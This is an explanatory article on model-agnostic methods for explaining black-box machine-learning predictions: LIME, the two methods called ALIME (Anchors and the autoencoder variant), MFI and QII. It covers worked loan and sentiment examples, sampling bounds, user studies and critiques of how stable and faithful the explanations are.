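# ALIME, MFI and QII: explaining a model's decisions without knowing how it was built

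## Explaining a model that can only be queried

ALIME, MFI (measure of feature importance) and QII (quantitative input influence) are methods for explaining the decisions of a trained machine-learning model. They date from 2016 to 2019 and belong to a field called explainable AI or interpretable machine learning. With each method, an analyst feeds the model inputs and uses the outputs to work out which parts of an input affected a decision. The analyst does not need to see inside the model or know how it was built.

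An explanation from these methods is a short rule or a few parts of the input with a number beside each. For example, if a bank's model rejects a loan application that consists of twelve facts about the applicant, the explanation might list income and length of employment as the facts that counted most against her. It would describe what the model computes, not whether the bank should lend on that basis.

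### The learning method and the learned function

A *learning method* is a procedure that turns past examples into a model. A decision-tree learner builds a sequence of yes-or-no questions. A support vector machine, in its basic form, computes the boundary that separates two classes of examples by the widest margin. Neural network training adjusts the numerical weights, often millions of them, that connect layers of simple arithmetic units.

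Training produces a *learned function* f, a fixed rule that takes an input x and returns an output f(x), such as the probability that an applicant will repay. The components of x are its *features*. The bank's model uses facts like age and income, while other models may use pixels or words. A tree, a support vector machine and a neural network trained on the same loan records have very different internal structures, but each takes twelve facts and returns one probability.

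*Black-box access* means being able to choose a model's inputs and see its outputs, but nothing inside it. Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (2016), compare it to software testing, in which the tester sets every input and sees every output. A loan applicant has much less access, seeing only one output for one input. Datta and colleagues expect the analyst to be the organisation that runs the system or an oversight body, and they assume that the analyst also has the data on which the system operates.

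A method is *model-agnostic* if it is defined using only the model's inputs and outputs, so that it applies whatever learning method produced f. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) describes a method that is not model-agnostic, SmoothGrad, which adds noise to an image many times and averages the resulting maps of pixel importance. Because those maps are computed from the model's derivatives, SmoothGrad suits neural networks but fails on a decision tree, whose output changes only in jumps.

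Mitros and Mac Namee (2018), in *A Categorisation of Post-hoc Explanations for Predictive Models*, also distinguish methods that describe what a model has learned overall from methods that explain a particular prediction. These explanations are called *global* and *local* respectively. They can disagree even when both are correct. For example, income may be the most important factor across all applicants but make no difference to one applicant with a recent bankruptcy.

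In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argue that models simple enough to read lose too much accuracy on hard tasks to replace opaque ones. For example, a model that judges whether a sentence is favourable has to handle a huge vocabulary and combinations such as negation, which no short list of rules does well. They add that a team using model-agnostic explanations can keep the same form of explanation when it replaces its model, and can compare the old and new models on equal terms. They concede that a black box may be unacceptable where law or ethics demands an exact explanation, and that there is little reason to prefer an opaque model where a small readable one is just as accurate.

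### LIME, step by step

Both methods called ALIME modify LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME's variants, reports that more than 21,000 papers had cited LIME by January 2025. LIME uses a simple function, called the *surrogate model*, to imitate f near one input, since f as a whole may be far too complicated to describe.

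LIME first restates the input in terms a person can understand. A text becomes a list of words, each marked present or absent, even if the model itself works on word embeddings (strings of numbers that represent words). An image becomes a set of patches of similar pixels, each either shown or greyed out.

1. Perturb the input. LIME makes many changed copies, choosing at random how many words to keep and which ones. From "I hate this movie" come "I hate movie", "I movie" and so on.
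2. Query the model. Each copy z goes to f, and LIME records the output f(z).
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original. The weight is π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ, the kernel width, sets how fast the weight falls off.
4. Fit a sparse linear surrogate g to the weighted copies. "Sparse" means that it uses at most K features. LIME picks the K features with Lasso, a form of regression that drives most coefficients to zero, and then sets their coefficients by least squares.
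5. Read the coefficients. A positive one means that the word pushes the output up near this input, and a negative one that it pushes the output down.

Ribeiro and colleagues state the goal as an optimisation problem. The explanation of x is the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g).

The first term is the loss, which measures how badly g imitates f near x. For linear surrogates it is the weighted squared error, the sum of π_x(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² over all copies z. The second term, Ω(g), measures how complex g is. For text, it is zero if g uses at most K words and infinite if g uses more, so K is a hard limit. g could also come from another family, such as decision trees with their depth as Ω, but Ribeiro and colleagues used only linear functions in their experiments.

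In a table of numbers, a feature can't naturally be made "absent", since every applicant has an age. LIME draws new values instead. The version that *ALIME* (Shankaranarayana and Runje, 2019) builds on draws the copies from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) and gives each copy less weight the greater its straight-line distance from x.

### A worked example

Take a model that scores how favourable a sentence is, from 0 to 1, and let LIME explain its score for "This is not bad". To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that LIME may delete only "not" and "bad", and that it queries each of the four possible sentences once. The scores here are invented. With σ = 1, and with the squared distance equal to the number of deleted words, the calculation looks like this:

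| Sentence | Words deleted | Model's score f | Weight | Surrogate's score g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This is not bad | 0 | 0.90 | 1.000 | 0.835 |
| This is not | 1 | 0.50 | 0.368 | 0.677 |
| This is bad | 1 | 0.10 | 0.368 | 0.277 |
| This is | 2 | 0.60 | 0.135 | 0.119 |

Weighted least squares gives g = 0.119 + 0.558·(not) + 0.158·(bad), where each bracketed term is 1 if the word is present and 0 if absent. Near this sentence, "not" adds about 0.56 to the score and "bad" adds about 0.16.

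The method should give "bad" a positive number here, because deleting the word from the original sentence lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.50. The surrogate has no term for the two words acting together, so it has to divide their joint effect between them. In their paper on model-agnostic interpretability, Ribeiro and colleagues used this same sentence with a real neural network and also found positive weights for both words. The table also shows that the surrogate is inaccurate for "This is", returning 0.119 when the true score is 0.60. The fit allows this error because that sentence has the smallest weight in the fitting.

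Anyone with black-box access can check such an explanation by changing the input and querying the model again. *LIME*, a blog post that accompanied the original paper in April 2016, explains a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) that sorts messages into Christianity and atheism. The forest gave one message a probability of 0.57 for atheism, and the explanation attributed 0.14 of that to the word "Host" and 0.12 to "NNTP". Deleting both words should therefore leave about 0.31, and the forest's new output was close to that. This confirmed the explanation. It also discredited the model, which had scored 92.4% on test data, because both words come from email headers and have nothing to do with religion.

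Ribeiro and colleagues also ran a more systematic test, training logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews. They limited each model to at most ten features for any review, so they knew the right answer in advance. LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of those features on average. The result is encouraging, but LIME is least needed for models like these, which are simple enough to read directly. For complex models, Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits. First, the chosen features may be unable to express what the model does. For example, which patches of a photograph are visible cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned images "retro". Second, if f curves sharply even close to x, no linear surrogate will be faithful there.

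### Unstable runs and an unclear neighbourhood

LIME can return different explanations when run twice on the same model and input, because it chooses at random which copies to query. Two deletable words allow only four copies, but thirty allow more than a billion, and LIME queries perhaps five thousand of them, chosen anew each time. In the two-word example, if a run missed the sentence "This is", three copies would remain. A linear function with three adjustable numbers would fit them exactly, and the coefficient of "bad" would be 0.40 instead of 0.158.

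In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues expected the weighting to make LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise". Later work has not supported this. Shankaranarayana and Runje treated the variation between runs as the main problem to solve, and *Regional Explanations* (2026) still lists it among LIME's limitations. Researchers now measure it routinely. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) describes repeating LIME on the same image, ranking the image regions by importance each time, and averaging the rank correlation over all pairs of runs, so that a value of 1 means every run gave the same ranking. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), which uses 5,000 perturbations per explanation, separately measures how much of the variation comes from the random seed alone.

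The neighbourhood is the harder problem, because more queries do not remove it. LIME explains f "near x", and the kernel width σ determines what counts as near. In the worked example, the coefficient of "bad" is a weighted average of two differences: 0.90 − 0.50, the word's effect when "not" is present, and 0.10 − 0.60, its effect when "not" is absent. At σ = 1 the first difference dominates and the coefficient is positive. It turns negative once σ exceeds about 2.1, and settles at −0.05 for very large σ. So for the same model and sentence, LIME can show "bad" raising or lowering the model's output, depending on a setting that most readers of the explanation will never see. LIME's inventors, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, raised a version of this objection within the year. Their paper *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) observes that even when an explanation is locally faithful, it is hard to know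 what the local region is, and therefore which other inputs the explanation covers.

Reducing one of the two weaknesses makes the other worse. With σ = 1, a copy that lacks ten words has a weight of about 0.00005 and contributes almost nothing to the fit. A narrow kernel therefore leaves few effective samples and makes the explanation less stable, while a wide one makes it more stable but less local. OptiLIME, one of the variants that *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) describes, searches for a width that balances stability and locality. DLIME, another variant, replaces random copies with clusters of existing data, so it returns the same explanation on every run, but that explanation may still misrepresent the model.

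It is difficult to judge how much progress this work represents. Knab and colleagues list 48 variants of LIME, and by a count of their table, 20 aim at stability and 11 at locality. They found no available code for about half of the methods. Many variants had been compared only with the original LIME, so it is unclear how they rank against one another. As of that survey, there was no agreed standard for evaluating them, and none of the proposed repairs for the two weaknesses seems to have been generally accepted.

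### How many queries are enough

A sample of queries can give a dependable estimate of a function's average output, even if the function's shape is unknown, provided the output has known limits. Suppose the analyst wants to know how often the bank's decision would change if an applicant's income were replaced with that of a random other applicant. She draws an applicant and a replacement income at random, queries the model before and after the replacement, and records 1 if the decision changed and 0 if it did not. (The original decisions are usually on file, so each trial needs only one new query.) She repeats this n times and uses the average of the results to estimate the average over all possible draws.

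Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem of 1963, bounds the gap between the two. If the n results are independent and each lies between 0 and 1, then the probability that the sample average misses the true average by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). To keep that probability at or below δ, it is enough to have

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, ε and δ are both 0.05. Dividing ln(40), about 3.689, by 0.005 gives 737.8, so 738 queries suffice. The formula has no term for the number of features or the kind of model, so 738 queries are enough for a decision tree with three questions or a neural network with a billion weights. Datta and colleagues, who rely on this bound for QII, note that it does not depend on the size of the dataset either.

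The argument depends on the output being bounded. A function that returns 1,000,000 for one input in 100,000 and 0 for the rest has an average of 10, yet 738 random queries will almost always return only zeros. If the output cannot exceed 1, the same rare input shifts the average by at most 0.00001, so missing it barely affects the estimate. If outputs range over an interval of width R instead of 1, the required number of queries grows by a factor of R².

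The number of queries required grows with the inverse square of the error ε, so reducing the error from 0.05 to 0.01 raises it to 18,445. Increasing the confidence adds far fewer queries. An analyst who wants 20 such averages, one for each of 20 features, all within 0.05 at once with 95% confidence, needs 1,337 queries for each average.

LIME's coefficients come from a regression and are not simple averages, so 738 queries do not guarantee them to within 0.05, and the instability described above is consistent with Hoeffding's inequality. The guarantee also holds only for the average under the *sampling distribution*, the rule by which the analyst draws her inputs. A different rule gives a different average, estimated just as accurately, and the inequality does not help her choose between them.

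### Two methods called ALIME, and MFI and QII

The name ALIME refers to two otherwise unrelated extensions of LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed the first, anchor-LIME or aLIME, in 2016. It replaces the linear surrogate with an if-then rule, such as "if this person has no education beyond high school, the model will almost always predict a low salary", which makes explicit which inputs the explanation covers. The second, proposed by Shankaranarayana and Runje in 2019, keeps the linear surrogate but changes how LIME measures closeness. It compresses inputs into a shorter code with a neural network called an autoencoder, then weights each sample by its distance from x in that code. In the survey by Knab and colleagues, the autoencoder method appears as ALIME and the rule-based one as Anchors, its later name.

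MFI and QII score features directly from the model's outputs, without building on LIME or fitting a surrogate. *Feature Importance Measure for Non-linear Learning Algorithms* (Vidovic, Müller and colleagues, 2016) defines MFI for the output of "an arbitrary learning machine". In its simplest form, MFI scores a feature by the model's average output over random inputs in which that feature has a given value. QII measures how much a chosen statistic of the model's decisions, such as the share of women whom a hiring system accepts, changes when the analyst replaces a feature with a random value and leaves the others alone. It uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory, to divide the influence among features that act together.

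## Anchor-LIME: a rule that holds a prediction in place

Anchor-LIME returns an if-then rule based on a few facts about the input. When those facts hold, the model almost always gives the same output, whatever the rest of the input is. Ribeiro and colleagues called such a rule an *anchor* because it holds the prediction in place.

They judged an explanation by whether a person can use it to predict what the model will do with new inputs. A rule's advantage here is that, unlike LIME's weights, it shows which inputs it covers.

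### Precision, coverage and the shortest rule

Let f be the model and x the input whose prediction needs explaining. A condition is a simple statement that is true of x, such as "income below $30,000". An anchor c is a conjunction of such conditions, which means that an input must meet all of them for the rule to apply. Its *precision* is

precision(c) = E[1(f(x) = f(z))],

where z is a random input that meets the conditions in c. The term 1(f(x) = f(z)) equals 1 if the model gives z the same output as x and 0 otherwise, and E denotes the average. A precision of 0.95 therefore means that the model repeats its decision for 95% of the inputs to which the rule applies.

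The *coverage* of a rule is the share of all inputs that meet its conditions. Both quantities depend on the sampling distribution. For tabular data, the 2016 method keeps x's values for the features in the rule and takes the other values from a random row of the dataset.

Adding a condition can never increase coverage, and it usually raises precision. A rule that repeats every fact about x has perfect precision but is useless, because it covers only x. To avoid such rules, Ribeiro and colleagues look for the shortest rule that is precise enough:

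minimise |c| subject to precision(c) ≥ 1 − ε.

Here |c| is the number of conditions and ε is the share of exceptions the analyst will tolerate. They use a rule's length to approximate the effort of reading and applying it, and expect shorter rules to cover more inputs.

### The greedy search

An exact solution is out of reach. Twelve features with one possible condition each already allow 4,096 rules, and every further feature doubles the number. The analyst also cannot compute any rule's precision exactly and has to estimate it from samples. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore ask only that the chosen rule be precise with high probability, and they build it one condition at a time:

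1. Start with an empty rule, which applies to every input.
2. Make a set of candidates, each of which adds one more condition to the current rule.
3. Draw samples that meet each candidate's conditions, query the model and estimate each candidate's precision.
4. Keep sampling until one candidate is clearly more precise than the others, and make it the current rule.
5. Stop if its precision is at least 1 − ε with enough confidence. Otherwise return to step 2.

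In step 4, one candidate clearly beats another when the gap between their estimates is too large to attribute to sampling error, as judged by Hoeffding's inequality. Ribeiro and colleagues took this idea from Hoeffding trees, which are decision trees grown from a stream of incoming data. Hoeffding trees are limited to the data that arrives, but an analyst with black-box access can choose her inputs and focus her queries on the candidates that are still close. The 2016 paper is short and omits the remaining details of the algorithm.

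### A loan example

Suppose the bank's model rejects an applicant who earns $24,000, started her current job eight months ago and rents her home. The analyst sets ε at 0.05, so a rule needs a precision of at least 0.95. The analyst considers three conditions and, for each rule, sends the model 4,000 samples. The counts are invented.

| Rule | Samples rejected (of 4,000) | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
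| (no conditions) | 1,600 | 0.40 | 100% |
| Income below $30,000 | 3,440 | 0.86 | 30% |
| Less than a year in current job | 2,960 | 0.74 | 25% |
| Rents home | 2,080 | 0.52 | 45% |
| Income below $30,000 and rents home | 3,520 | 0.88 | 18% |
| Income below $30,000 and less than a year in current job | 3,880 | 0.97 | 9% |

Low income is the best single condition, but the model still accepts one in seven of those samples, so the rule fails. Adding short time in the job raises the precision to 0.97, so the rule passes, but it then covers 9% of applicants instead of 30%.

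The analyst could have chosen the first condition with far fewer queries. After 100 samples per condition, the margin of error is about 0.15 (at 95% confidence for all three conditions together), which is too wide to separate 0.86 from 0.74. After 670 samples per condition, the margin is just under 0.06, and low income clearly has the highest precision. The final check needs more samples because 0.97 is so close to the threshold. Hoeffding's inequality requires 3,745 samples for 95% confidence that the true precision is at least 0.95. These figures assume that the analyst looks at the results once. If she checks after every batch, she needs a somewhat wider margin.

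The rule gives sufficient conditions for rejection, so it would be a mistake to read it as advice. The applicant could wait until she has been in her job for a year and still be rejected. Only a quarter of the low-income samples had a short time in the job, and the model rejected 86% of all the low-income samples. Even if it rejected every sample in that quarter, it must also have rejected at least 81% of the rest.

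### Tests with simulated users

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchor-LIME on two public datasets. The first, *adult*, contains census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The second contains hospital records used to predict whether a patient will be readmitted within 30 days, after 30 days or never. For each dataset they trained a gradient-boosted classifier of 400 decision trees, in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. They produced explanations for one part of the data, with ε set to 0.05, and measured precision and coverage on another part.

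A program stood in for human users and applied each rule to every test input that met its conditions. For LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues had to guess how a user would apply a linear explanation. They assumed she would apply it to every input within some distance τ of the original, and they tried a range of values for τ. At any level of coverage, the rules were more precise than the linear explanations. LIME did particularly badly on the hospital data, which has more features, and they attribute this to distance being less informative when there are many features.

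They also gave the simulated user several explanations at once, using a procedure called submodular pick to choose a set that covered as many inputs as possible. Two simple rules per dataset covered 65% of the input space for adult and 81% for hospital readmission with high precision, so a model of 400 trees can behave quite simply over most of its inputs.

It is unclear how far these results carry over to other tasks. Ribeiro and colleagues note that simple behaviour over a large region suits their method. The comparison with LIME also depends on the assumption about distance, and they concede that only experiments with people could show how precise LIME's readers are.

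### Rules for words and images

The 2016 paper also gives examples from language and vision, where only some of the rules were reassuring. The first model, from the software library spaCy, was a part-of-speech tagger, which labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. It tagged "play" as a verb in "I want to play ball", and the anchor was that the previous word is a particle. In "I went to a play yesterday", it tagged "play" as a noun, and the anchor was that the previous word is a determiner, such as "a". Both are sound rules of English grammar, which suggests the tagger had learned the right patterns.

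The second model was Inception V3, a neural network that classifies images, and it labelled one picture "zebra". The method divided the picture into patches and searched for an anchor, a set of patches that was enough to keep the label. When those patches stayed fixed and other random images replaced the rest of the picture, the network still predicted "zebra" around 95% of the time. The anchor included neither the animal's head nor all four legs, so the network was recognising zebras by a pattern quite different from the one people use.

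The third model answered questions about a photograph. When asked "What is the mustache made of?", it answered "banana", and the anchor was the word "What". With the image unchanged, the model gave the same answer about 95% of the time to questions containing that word, including "What is the ground made of?". For another question the anchor was "many", and the model almost always answered "2" when that word was present. The rest of the question had little effect on the answer. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that a linear explanation would have shown this less clearly, since a reader cannot tell from a large weight on "What" when the word decides the answer.

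### The 2018 version

The method became better known under the name Anchors, after a longer paper by the same three researchers. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, made coverage the goal of the search:

maximise coverage(c) subject to P(precision(c) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here τ is the precision threshold, not a distance as in the LIME comparison above. They set τ at 0.95 and δ, the accepted risk that the rule falls short, at 0.05. The change matters because the shortest rule is not always the broadest. In the loan example, the single condition "bankrupt within the past year" might reach 0.95 precision while covering 1% of applicants. The 2016 objective would rank it above a two-condition rule that covers 9%.

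A greedy search also cannot undo a bad first choice. The 2018 version therefore uses *beam search*, which keeps the ten most precise candidates at each step and extends all of them. A candidate becomes the best rule if it passes the threshold and covers more inputs than the best rule so far. The search discards any candidate that covers fewer inputs than the best rule, because adding conditions cannot increase its coverage.

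The 2018 version compares candidate rules with an algorithm called KL-LUCB instead of Hoeffding bounds. The algorithm comes from the study of "multi-armed bandits", in which a gambler tries to find the best of several slot machines in as few plays as possible. Each candidate rule corresponds to a machine, and each query to the model is a play that returns 1 if the prediction stays the same. At every step the algorithm samples from two candidates, the one with the highest estimate and the other candidate with the highest upper bound. It stops when the second can no longer be better than the first by more than a small tolerance, set at 0.1.

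The bounds in KL-LUCB are tighter than Hoeffding's when precision is near 1, as it usually is for anchors. With the simplest bound of this type, confirming the final rule in the loan example would take 614 samples instead of 3,745. Ribeiro and colleagues report that every explanation in their paper took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

One classifier was trained on loan records from the website Lending Club. An anchor for its prediction "bad loan" was a credit score of 649 or less. An anchor for "good loan" combined a score between 649 and 699 with a loan amount between $5,400 and $10,000. Another classifier predicted whether people released from prison would be arrested again. One of its anchors for "re-arrested" combined being male, black and unmarried with having one to five prior offences and a crime that was not against property. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that the model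 would be unfair if courts used it for bail decisions. The anchor is good reason for suspicion, but it does not show how the prediction would change if only the person's race were different.

### What the user study measured

The 2018 paper repeated the simulated comparison on three datasets, with three types of model for each. The anchors' average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%. A simulated user who applied LIME's explanations to every input was right 65.7% to 81.0% of the time. When the researchers tuned LIME to match the anchors' precision, which no real user could do, neither method had consistently higher coverage. For the boosted trees, LIME covered 20.2% of the adult data and anchors covered 9.7%, but on the lending data LIME covered 9.1% and anchors covered 28.4%.

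They then ran a study with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. For the adult and re-arrest data, participants looked at ten predictions without explanations and then tried to predict the model's output for ten new cases. They repeated the prediction task after seeing one explanation, and again after seeing two. For two photographs, they predicted a question-answering model's answers to 20 questions, before and after seeing explanations. Participants were asked to choose "I don't know" unless they were very confident. Precision here is the share of attempted answers that were correct, and coverage is the share of cases they attempted.

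| Task | Precision: no explanation | Precision: LIME | Precision: anchor | Coverage: no explanation | Coverage: LIME | Coverage: anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 54.8% | 68.3% | 100.0% | 79.6% | 89.2% | 43.1% |
| Re-arrest | 83.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% | 63.5% | 55.4% | 24.6% |
| Photograph 1 | 61.5% | 57.5% | 93.0% | 39.8% | 71.5% | 31.9% |
| Photograph 2 | 68.4% | 76.3% | 98.9% | 30.8% | 54.2% | 27.3% |

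The table shows the results after one explanation. Participants were also faster with anchors, taking 13 seconds per prediction on the adult data, compared with 28.5 with LIME. After a second explanation, LIME's precision on the re-arrest data fell to 72.9%, while that of anchors was 95.8%. On the adult data, however, LIME was slightly ahead, at 89.9% against 87.4%. In a poll, 21 of the 26 participants preferred anchors.

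Ribeiro and colleagues take these results as evidence that people understand a model better with anchors. The results may show only that anchors help people recognise when they do not know. Multiplying precision by coverage gives roughly the share of all cases, including skipped ones, that participants predicted correctly. On the adult data this share is 61% with LIME and 43% with anchors, and LIME is also ahead on the other three tasks. But LIME's users also made many more confident mistakes, in about 28% of the adult cases, where anchor users made none. Anchors therefore suit settings where a wrong belief about the model does more harm than admitting ignorance. The sample was small, and all the participants knew some machine learning.

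### Software, and how it differs from the paper

Two open-source implementations are available. The researchers published one, which was last changed in July 2022, according to an April 2024 record on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The other is part of alibi, a library from the company Seldon. According to Seldon's documentation page *Anchors*, it uses a default threshold of 0.95, queries the model in batches of 100 and estimates coverage from 10,000 samples.

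The researchers' own code for text, which *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) examined, does not always follow the 2018 paper. The paper describes replacing words outside the rule with similar words of the same part of speech, so that the samples remain readable sentences. By default, the code instead replaces each of those words, with probability one half, with a placeholder for an unknown word. It also looks for the shortest rule, as in 2016, because coverage can take a lot of computation and the user may have no collection of documents on which to measure it. Alibi can replace words with the placeholder, with similar words, or with words generated by a language model.

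Speed remains a concern. The Alan Turing Institute lists the amount of sampling the method needs, especially with many features, as one of its limitations. *MAnchors* (2025) addresses this by storing rules from earlier explanations and adapting them to new inputs.

### Very long and very short rules

Anchors become long when a prediction is near the model's decision boundary. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a man to whom a classifier assigned a 57% probability of earning more than $50,000. Almost any change to his record would have reversed the prediction, so the anchor needed conditions on nine of his twelve features, including his age range, race, occupation and country. Such a rule covers hardly anyone else. They point out that readers can at least see from its length that the case is a close one, but that LIME may be preferable here because its weights still give some idea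 of which features push the prediction in each direction.

The opposite case is a rule with no conditions. If a bank's model approves 97% of applicants, the empty rule has a precision of 0.97 for anyone it approves. The method then returns no conditions, although there may be interesting reasons why the model approved a particular applicant. Seldon warns that this can happen when one outcome is much more common than the others.

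The alibi software sorts continuous features such as age into ranges, and two people in the same ranges can receive different predictions. Even a rule that lists every feature may therefore have a precision below 0.95. If no rule reaches 0.95, alibi returns the one with the highest coverage, so users should check the reported precision before relying on it.

Like LIME's explanations, short rules can also vary from run to run, though partly for a different reason. When a model is very confident about a text, many different sets of words pass the threshold, and the researchers' code picks among them more or less at random. Lopardo and colleagues measured this with a logistic model of Yelp reviews, for which they could compute each word's true influence. They compared the words in each anchor with the most influential words, on a scale where 1 means the two sets are identical. The average was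 0.35 over all positive reviews and 0.80 over the positive reviews the model was least confident about.

### Exceptions, and the choice of samples

The sampling distribution can affect the rule in ways that are hard to foresee. Lopardo and colleagues describe a model that labels a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", the anchor correctly contains both words. But if "very" appears five times, it drops out of the rule. The code replaces each copy with probability one half, so all five disappear in only one sample out of 32, or about 3%. That is within the 5% tolerance, so "good" alone is accepted as the anchor. With four copies, they would all disappear in 6.25% of samples, and both words would stay in the rule.

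Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge in their 2018 paper that pasting parts of one picture onto another produces samples that look like nothing in the real world. They consider designing realistic samples an open problem for every explanation method that changes inputs.

Researchers in formal methods, who prove properties of software mathematically, have made a stronger objection. The 2018 paper describes an anchor as a rule under which changes to the other features "do not matter". *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) argues that, if this were true, it should be provable for each rule. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva had already tested this in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019). They translated boosted-tree models into logical formulas and searched all possible inputs for one that met an anchor's conditions but received a different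 prediction. They found one for 80.5% of the anchors on the adult data, 99.4% on the re-arrest data and 99.7% on a German credit dataset, but only 3.0% on the lending data.

These numbers are less damaging than they look, because anchors allow exceptions in 5% of cases by design, while this test fails a rule for a single exception anywhere, even in a combination of features that no real person has. Some exceptions do occur in real data, though. For a model that classifies animals, the anchor for calling a pit viper a reptile was that it has no hair, milk, teeth or fins. A toad in the same dataset also meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian.

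Exact rules are also longer. On the German credit data, rules without exceptions needed nine conditions on average, compared with 2.2 for anchors. A reader may reasonably prefer the short rule if she knows it has exceptions.

A fairer test would measure how common the exceptions are. In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues estimated the share of possible inputs on which an anchor holds. They used small neural networks that they could write as logical formulas. The anchors were fairly accurate on some datasets and rather inaccurate on others. Their count gives every permitted combination of features equal weight, whereas Anchors draws its samples from real records, so a rule could pass one test and fail the other even if both were done correctly. Both kinds of formal check also need the model's internal structure, so an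 analyst with only black-box access cannot run them and has to judge a rule by the samples she chooses to draw.

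## Autoencoder ALIME: a different measure of closeness for LIME

Autoencoder ALIME keeps LIME's linear surrogate but changes the measure of how close each sample is to the input. Shankaranarayana and Runje designed it for tabular data, mainly in healthcare. They wanted repeated runs to give consistent explanations without making the surrogate less accurate.

The ALIME paper considers two simpler fixes for LIME. LIME could query many more samples, but the paper predicts that the surrogate would then fit less well near the input. It could also replace the random samples with the model's training records, as DLIME does. The paper argues that a model may have memorised those records, so its outputs on them may not show how it treats a new patient. It therefore keeps the random samples and looks for a better way to choose among them.

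### Denoising autoencoders

ALIME compresses inputs with an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an input into a shorter list of numbers, called the code, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximate copy of the input. Because the code is shorter, some information is lost, and training preserves what most helps to reconstruct typical records. For example, if two blood measurements nearly always rise and fall together, one number can represent both.

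A *denoising* autoencoder learns from damaged inputs. Shankaranarayana and Runje first standardise the training data, which puts all features on the same scale, and then add a small amount of random noise η to each record. The network receives the noisy record and has to reproduce the clean one. Training minimises the sum over all records x of

‖x − Dec(Enc(x + η))‖²,

where Enc is the encoder and Dec the decoder. To remove the noise, the network has to learn how the features of real records relate to one another.

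Researchers often describe real data as lying on a *manifold*, a curved surface inside the much larger space of possible inputs. Shankaranarayana and Runje argue that autoencoders learn this surface well, so they expect distances between codes to define a better neighbourhood than straight-line distances between inputs.

### The algorithm

1. Train a denoising autoencoder on the model's training data.
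2. Draw a large pool of m random points from a Gaussian distribution.
3. Encode every point in the pool and store the codes.
4. To explain an input x, encode it and compute the distance d(y) = |Enc(y) − Enc(x)| for each point y in the pool.
5. Keep the n points with the smallest distances.
6. Give each of these points the weight e^(−d(y)).
7. Query the model at these points and fit a ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients.
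8. Report the coefficients as the explanation.

The regression uses the original features, not the autoencoder's code, so the reader still sees one number for age and another for each blood test. ALIME performs the first three steps only once and reuses the results for every later explanation, which saves time.

The paper's pseudocode, Algorithm 2, differs from this description. It takes the nearby points from the training set, not from the generated points as in the text. The text is almost certainly right, given the objection to training records. The pseudocode also gives the weight as e^(−y), where y is a data point and not a distance, and it has no line that queries the model. Finally, the pseudocode keeps the n nearest points, while the method in the text discards points beyond a fixed distance. For an unusual patient, a fixed distance may leave almost no points, whereas the n-nearest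 rule always finds enough by including points that are further away.

ALIME draws the pool in advance. Once the pool and the autoencoder are fixed, none of the remaining steps is random, so the method returns the same explanation every time. A different pool would have given a different explanation, but the user doesn't see that variation. Shankaranarayana and Runje avoided this problem in their experiments by drawing new points for every run.

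ALIME's weight e^(−d) has no adjustable setting, so the scale of the code determines the width of the neighbourhood, as the kernel width σ does in LIME. Suppose a second autoencoder multiplies every code by 3 and divides by 3 again before decoding. It reconstructs every record exactly as well as the first, but a point at distance 1 moves to distance 3, and its weight falls from 0.37 to 0.05. Both versions are equally good under the training objective, so the width of the neighbourhood depends partly on which one training happens to produce.

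### When an implausible point counts as close

Distances between codes can also give more weight to the wrong points. In an invented example, loan applicants have two standardised features, income x1 and monthly spending x2, which normally rise and fall together. The encoder compresses them into the single number z = (x1 + x2)/√2, and the input is the average applicant, (0, 0), whose code is 0. The table compares ALIME's weights with LIME's, using e^(−distance) for both, as Shankaranarayana and Runje do.

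| Sample | Straight-line distance | LIME's weight | Distance in the code | ALIME's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1): high income, high spending | 1.41 | 0.24 | 1.41 | 0.24 |
| (1, −1): high income, low spending | 1.41 | 0.24 | 0 | 1.00 |
| (3, −3): very high income, very low spending | 4.24 | 0.01 | 0 | 1.00 |

LIME gives the first two samples the same weight, but ALIME gives the implausible applicant, (1, −1), four times the weight of the plausible one. Even (3, −3) gets the maximum weight under ALIME.

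The selection of points makes this worse. If the pool contains 10,000 points with the two features drawn independently, the 1,000 nearest by distance in the code spread about 14 times as far along the line x1 = −x2 as across it. The regression therefore mostly measures how the model responds when income rises and spending falls, a change that hardly any real applicants show.

Among linear encoders with a one-number code, the one in this example best reconstructs two standardised features that move together. It does so by discarding the difference between them, which barely varies in real data, but that difference is what makes (1, −1) implausible.

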